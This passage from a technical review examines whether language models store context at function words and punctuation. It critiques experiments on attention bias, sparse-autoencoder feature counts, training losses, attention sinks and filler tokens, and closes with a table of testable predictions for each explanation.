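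Here $s_{q,j}$ is the normal score that position $q$ gives to position $j$. They tried values of $\delta$ up to 2.0, using the same value in all heads and layers. At the highest value, attention to function tokens rose by 16 percent in OPT and 24 percent in LLaMA-1B.

The intervention brought no consistent gain. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances up to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond that. LLaMA-3B got worse by as much as 5 points, but in only two runs. The paper doesn't define the outcome measure for this experiment. Its only formula for "degradation" describes how attention declines with distance, so it isn't clear that these percentage points measure prediction quality.

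The measured increase in attention is also suspiciously small. A $\delta$ of 2.0 multiplies the weight of a function token by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If function tokens normally received 30 percent of the attention, they should now receive 76 percent, or 2.5 times as much. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 equals its average attention to all tokens five places back in an earlier experiment, so the 16 percent may refer to tokens of every kind at that distance. The check covered only this distance, so it doesn't show how attention further back changed.

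Biasing attention toward function tokens could produce a null result even if those tokens held a great deal of context. The bias also applies in the first layers, where a comma's representation does not yet contain context from earlier words. It reduces attention to content words that particular heads may depend on. And if a model already gets all the context it can use from the comma, attending to it more strongly would not help. Preventing later words from attending to function tokens would test dependence better than encouraging them to do so.

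Dangal and Shakya conclude more broadly that the decline of attention with distance doesn't limit what a model can retrieve. In their last experiment, a text contained four facts about invented names, and they counted how often the model ranked the right name above the other three. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

| Model | Fall in attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked highest at 80 tokens |
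|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

They mistakenly claim that the difference between LLaMA-1B and OPT runs opposite to what the decline in attention would predict, and they consider it their best evidence. OPT's attention declines less and OPT retrieves more names, as predicted. GPT-2 also fits the pattern, though three models that differ in many ways can't establish a connection. Comparisons within each model support their view better, since LLaMA-1B and OPT retrieved more names at longer distances, where attention is weaker. But longer distances also put more text between the facts, which may have made them easier to keep apart.

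From these results, Dangal and Shakya infer by elimination that function tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute rather than through the attention they receive. They did not read, erase or exchange any hidden states in their experiments, and the apparent benefit of added commas, which they cite as support, depends on a control that was more disruptive than the commas. Their distinction is also too sharp, because a later position can use the state at a comma only by attending to it. The results are equally consistent with a comma's state mattering a great deal at a modest attention weight and with it hardly mattering at all.

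## Why function words and punctuation might collect context

Razzhigaev and colleagues' decoder recovered the prefix best at determiners and punctuation marks. If this ranking reflects the hidden states and not just the decoder's training, something must cause models to store more context at "the" or a full stop than at a noun. Several explanations are possible, and some would account for part of the evidence even if these tokens stored no context.

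### Predicting an open next word

After "Machu", the next token is almost certainly "Picchu", whatever came before. But nearly any noun could follow "In Peru, the", and the wider context determines whether "capital" is more likely than "piano". Context therefore improves next-token prediction more at "the" than at "Machu", so training should lead the model to collect more context at "the".

If this is right, the same function token should hold different amounts of context in different places. The state at "of" should contain less information about the prefix in "the United States of", where "America" is nearly certain to come next, than in "a history of", where the next word is open.

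Zhang and colleagues developed the idea into their function token hypothesis. They propose that when a model processes a text, function tokens activate the features of the context that best predict the next token. A feature is a component of the hidden state that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "Russia". They also propose that during training, the model learns new features by trying to predict the content tokens that follow function tokens.

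They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Gemma2-9B. This is a network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary, in this case one with 1,048,576 entries. They ran the model on about 5 million tokens of web text and linked a token to a feature if the token activated it at least once. The table gives the share of features linked to the most frequent tokens.

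| Tokens | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23.2% | 51.3% | 37.2% |
| Full stop and comma | 32.0% | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 48.5% | 76.5% | 68.3% |

Frequency alone could produce numbers like these. The full stop makes up about 2.3 percent of the corpus, so 5 million tokens contain roughly 115,000 of them. Suppose every occurrence of every token activates 20 features, drawn at random from a million. The expected share of features that a token activates at least once in $n$ occurrences is

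$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

This gives 90 percent for the full stop and 0.2 percent for a noun that occurs 100 times, even though each state contains the same number of features. Real features are not drawn at random, but the example shows why the count is not enough to conclude that a full stop's state holds more context than a noun's. A fairer comparison would use the same number of occurrences of each token.

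The differences between layers are more informative, because a token's frequency is the same in every layer. The full stop's share more than doubles between layers 9 and 20, which would be consistent with it collecting context between those layers. But each layer has its own dictionary, and the same increase may occur at nouns.

### Losses during training

Zhang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on 627 billion tokens, one with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers and one with 1.5 billion parameters and only two layers. They sorted the predictions into four groups:

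| Current token → next token | Loss, 1.5B model | Loss, 8B model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 0.61 |
| Content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 0.61 |
| Function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 0.25 |
| Content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 0.26 |

Content tokens are hardest to predict after function tokens. The 8B model's losses, measured in nats, correspond to about 72 equally likely options after a function token and 22 after a content token. Some of this difference probably comes from how models split words, because most word fragments count as content tokens and the end of a long word is easy to predict from its beginning.

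Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting content tokens after function tokens dominates training. That depends on how many such predictions there are, as well as on the loss for each. Function tokens make up 40 percent of the text. If a share $x$ of all predictions goes from a function token to a content token, a share of $0.6 - x$ goes from one content token to another. In the 8B model, the function-to-content group contributes more to the total loss only if

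$$4.27\,x > 3.08\,(0.6 - x), \qquad \text{so} \quad x > 0.25$$

If the type of the next token did not depend on the current one, $x$ would be 0.24, just below this threshold. Nouns tend to follow articles, which raises $x$, but sequences such as "of the" lower it. We therefore can't tell from the losses per prediction which group dominates.

A high loss also doesn't mean that a model has much left to learn. Some of the uncertainty after "the" would remain for any model, because a writer could have continued in many ways. The larger model improved on content tokens by 0.61 nats whether they followed a function token or another content token. If it improved mainly by bringing more context to function tokens, we would expect a bigger improvement on the content tokens that follow them.

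The number of features grew during training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute primarily to the function-to-content predictions. They measured the number of features in the two-layer model after 3,000, 50,000 and 130,000 steps. The features and predictions improved over the same period, but so did everything else the model was learning. One could test the connection by leaving errors after function tokens out of the training loss and checking whether the model develops fewer features.

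### Context for the next word or for later words

Even if all this evidence were sound, it would mostly concern the next word, and not what later positions read.

Zhang and colleagues steered Gemma2-9B-it by adding features to the hidden state at the last newline of a prompt. The model normally answers "Japan" when asked where Mount Fuji is. It answered "Russia" with the "Russia" feature added, and gave the Chinese word for the United Kingdom with "Speak Chinese" and "UK" added together. When asked for a university, it could be steered to Moscow State University. The experiment is limited because the newline comes right before the reply, so it has the same special role as the last colon in a prompt that ends in "Answer:". Zhang and colleagues had also chosen the layer and the features for their effect at this newline.

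*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a group of features that are most active at words such as "is" and "the" and lie in the later half of the network. Its software names each feature after a nearby content word, which for an article is the word that follows. This looks like preparation for the next word. However, the paper's definition of the group includes the late position, so that position is not an independent finding.

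A text in which the context is useless for the next word but necessary later would separate the two purposes:

"The parcel for Anna is red. The parcel for Omar is blue. The parcel for Anna is"

The word after the first full stop is "The" whatever colour Anna's parcel is, so the state at the full stop doesn't need to include "red" to predict it. The state would need to include "red" to store the sentence for later use. Even if "red" can be decoded there, that would not show that later positions use it.

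To test that, an experimenter can replace only the keys and values at the first full stop with those from a text where Anna's parcel is green. If the model then becomes more likely to end the text with "green", later positions read the colour from the full stop.

Chauhan and colleagues' puzzles resemble this text, because Ben's colour does not help predict the next sentence. Their successful swaps at full stops in GPT-2 and DeepSeek are therefore evidence that the models store information there, at least when fine-tuned on such puzzles.

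Training on next-word prediction can also directly train the model to store context for later words. If the model fails to predict "red" at the end of the text, gradient descent adjusts every weight that contributed to the error, including those that computed the keys and values at the full stop. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites several studies in which the states at one token helped to predict tokens further on. Context collected to predict the next word may often serve this purpose too, because every later position can use it.

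### The end of a sentence

A full stop might collect context because of its position. Information moves only forwards, so no word before the last has access to the whole sentence. The last word does, but nothing yet marks the sentence as finished, since "The drug is not safe" could continue with "for children". The full stop is the first position where the sentence is clearly complete, which makes it a convenient place for a summary.

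According to this explanation, the last token of any unit should collect information, whatever kind of token it is. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found such a case inside words, with no function token involved. The paper compared sequences of 16 tokens that ended in a four-token word with others that did not. One attention head in Pythia-2.8B moved information from earlier tokens to the last token of the word. However, a model has to join the fragments of a word before it can use the word's meaning, so the result may not extend to sentences.

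Comparing full stops with each other would be a good test, because the one in "Dr. Smith" and the one at the end of a sentence can be the same token, with the same frequency and lack of meaning. If position matters, only the one at the end of the sentence should hold a summary. Dangal and Shakya claim that boundaries explain why some of their inserted commas worked better than others, but their controls were too weak to establish this.

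Position does not explain why determiners score well, since "the" usually comes at the beginning of a phrase. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the text between any two function tokens as a chunk, so that "the" also ends one chunk and the next token starts another. But if every function token ends a chunk by definition, the explanation no longer predicts which function tokens hold more context than others.

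### Spare room

The state at "harbour" has to represent a harbour, and may also have to include details that later positions use, such as whether the harbour is old or whose it is. A comma has almost no meaning of its own, so its state may have more room for context. If so, the state at a vague noun such as "thing" should hold more information about the prefix than the state at "harbour", and the advantage of function tokens should shrink in models with longer vectors.

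This is a conjecture, and its premise that space is scarce is doubtful. Sastre and Rosá fitted whole passages into single vectors, although they had to optimise each vector for its text. But hidden states usually represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Even if there were room for both, a noun's own features could make context harder to read from the same state.

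### Frequency

A model could learn to collect context at commas because a comma is nearly always available, even if any other common token would have worked as well. A rare word gives a model few chances to learn a special use for it. Commas make up 3.6 percent of the tokens that Zhang and colleagues counted and occur in 95 percent of the documents. One pass through their training corpus would contain about 22 billion commas.

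Dangal and Shakya calculate how many positions in English text are close enough to an article, preposition or punctuation mark to receive context from it. Each of the three types covers 83 to 89 percent of positions, and together they cover 96 to 98 percent. Content tokens are also dense, however, so this availability doesn't explain why a model would prefer function tokens.

If function words collect context because they are frequent, equally common words should collect similar amounts, whatever their grammatical class. "Time" and "if" each make up about 0.10 percent of the corpus, and "people" and "than" about 0.08 percent. Finding that "if" holds much more context than "time" would count against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' results can't show whether it does, because all four words are on their list of function tokens. Frequency is therefore an untested explanation of what models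 do, and it may also bias the decoder and the feature counts.

### Attention with nothing to do

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot skip a position when it has nothing useful to add. It can get a similar effect by giving most of its weight to an attention sink, a token whose value vector is close to zero. In most models, the sink is the first token of the text. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52 percent of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024).

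Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, examined how attention sinks work in Llama-3 8B. The first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, but its keys align with the queries from nearly every position, so it attracts attention and passes on very little. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. This applied to 99 percent of heads with ordinary text and 91 percent with random tokens, so the pattern depends little on the text's meaning.

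They then trained small models with an extra position in every head. Its key was learnable, but they fixed its value at zero so it could not transmit anything. The sink moved to this position in 73 percent of the heads and vanished from the first token. The model predicted text as well as before, with a loss of 3.72 compared with 3.73. When they gave the extra position a large fixed value, the heads mostly stopped using it and the sink returned to the first token. In another version, they removed the requirement that the attention weights add up to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18 to 0.4 percent, and the loss was 3.70.

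Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much the layers mix the states at different positions. Too much mixing would make the states hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much more if they had removed the marker at the beginning of the text, which normally serves as the sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that sinks are necessary for tasks in which the model should act only after a trigger.

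One head in Gemma 7B shows that punctuation can be the opposite of a sink. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start marker. Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe had the largest value vector and the start marker the smallest, so the head has almost no effect unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

In some models, full stops and newlines are attention sinks too. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, and note that the tokens acting as sinks vary between models and have no fixed position. In their own training runs, the sink's location depended on the data. When they always put the same token in second or third place, that token became the sink instead of the first one.

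Even "the" can attract this kind of attention when there is no context to store. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models texts that repeat one word, such as "the the the". In the middle layers, the repeated tokens had attention scores similar to those of the first token in a normal sentence. Gu and colleagues proved that in models with no position vectors, or with only relative ones, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical hidden states, so the model processes every "the" as it would the first token.

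Sinks also complicate ablation. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a full stop with a value of 0, and a weight of 0.2 to "Peru" with a value of 1. Its output is 0.2. If an experimenter prevents the head from attending to the full stop, all the weight moves to "Peru" and the output rises to 1.0. The model may now make mistakes even though the full stop held no information.

One can distinguish a sink from a summary by keeping the attention weights fixed and replacing only the full stop's value with the average value at full stops in other texts. If the full stop is a pure sink, the output changes almost not at all, and in the example it stays at 0.2. If the full stop holds a summary, the model loses the information specific to this text, and using the value from one other text instead of the average should push the answer towards that text. Tigges and colleagues ran a similar test in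 which they replaced whole comma states with their average. Accuracy dropped, which shows that those commas were more than sinks. A token can be a sink for one head and a source of information for another, so the test has to cover individual heads as well as the whole model.

### Extra computation at empty tokens

Every additional token gives a model another position at which to compute, so a comma might help even if the model never uses it to store the preceding text.

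Pfau and colleagues showed this by putting rows of dots between a question and its answer. In one task, the model gets a list of two-digit numbers and has to decide whether it can pick three whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A small four-layer Llama model failed on the harder versions when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100 percent with dots.

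They describe how the dots could help:

1. In one layer, each dot attends to two of the inputs and adds them. One dot might add 22 and 13 to get 35.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a third input that completes the sum. For 35, this is 75.
3. The answer position checks whether any dot has found a match.

The model had to learn this from training examples with the separate additions written out. Examples with more natural, step-by-step reasoning were not enough. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from dots.

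Some newer models benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion). Filler tokens raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent in DeepSeek and from 18 to 36 percent in Kimi. On a simpler task, dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters gave results around 10 points lower. Scrambled tokens have no more meaning than ordered ones, so a position's usefulness depends on more than a lack of meaning.

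Brauer and colleagues also found computed results at the filler positions. When DeepSeek had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared in the states at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. The question contains none of these numbers, so the states at the dots aren't just a copy of the prefix. Next-word prediction can't explain the numbers either, because the next token after a dot is usually another dot.

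To test whether the model uses these results, they swapped the keys and values at the filler positions between two questions that required different facts. In DeepSeek, the answer to the other question rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. In the two-fact task, swapping only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable had 93 percent of the effect of swapping the whole filler region, while swapping the other 41 had little effect. An attention sink could not transmit the answer to a different question.

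Storage and computation are hard to separate here because the model has to keep a result at a dot until it reads that result at the answer position. For ordinary punctuation, the order of the text helps separate them. Filler tokens before the question gave no benefit in Brauer and colleagues' tasks. At a comma in a passage before the question, the model can store a fact from the passage, but it cannot do computation that depends on the question. If swapping the comma's state changes the answer, the model is using something it had already gathered from the passage.

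Brauer and colleagues often added dozens of filler tokens, whereas a sentence has only a few commas and full stops. The earlier tests of ordinary punctuation also used much smaller models. Extra computation of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain most of those results, but it could matter more in very large models.

### Predictions of each explanation

Several of these explanations could be true at once, because a full stop is common, has little meaning and ends a sentence. The table lists results that would help distinguish between the explanations.

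| Explanation | Where or when the effect should be strongest | Result that would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open next word | Before a word that is hard to predict | "Of" holds as much context before a certain word as before an open one | Feature counts and training losses, both with other possible causes |
| Storage for later words | At tokens whose context the model needs later | Swapping keys and values never changes later answers | Swaps at full stops worked in two of three fine-tuned models |
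| End of a unit | At the last token of a word, phrase or sentence | The full stop in "Dr." holds as much as one that ends a sentence | An attention head that gathers word fragments; no explanation for determiners |
| Spare room | At tokens with little meaning, especially in models with short vectors | "Thing" holds no more context than "harbour" | Conjecture |
| Frequency | At common words of any class | "If" holds much more context than "time" | Conjecture |
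| Attention sink | When a head has nothing to add | Replacing values with their average changes the answer | Strong for the first token; varies between models for punctuation |
| Extra computation | Between a question and its answer | Other filler tokens in the same places do not help | Strong for filler tokens in two very large models; untested for ordinary punctuation |
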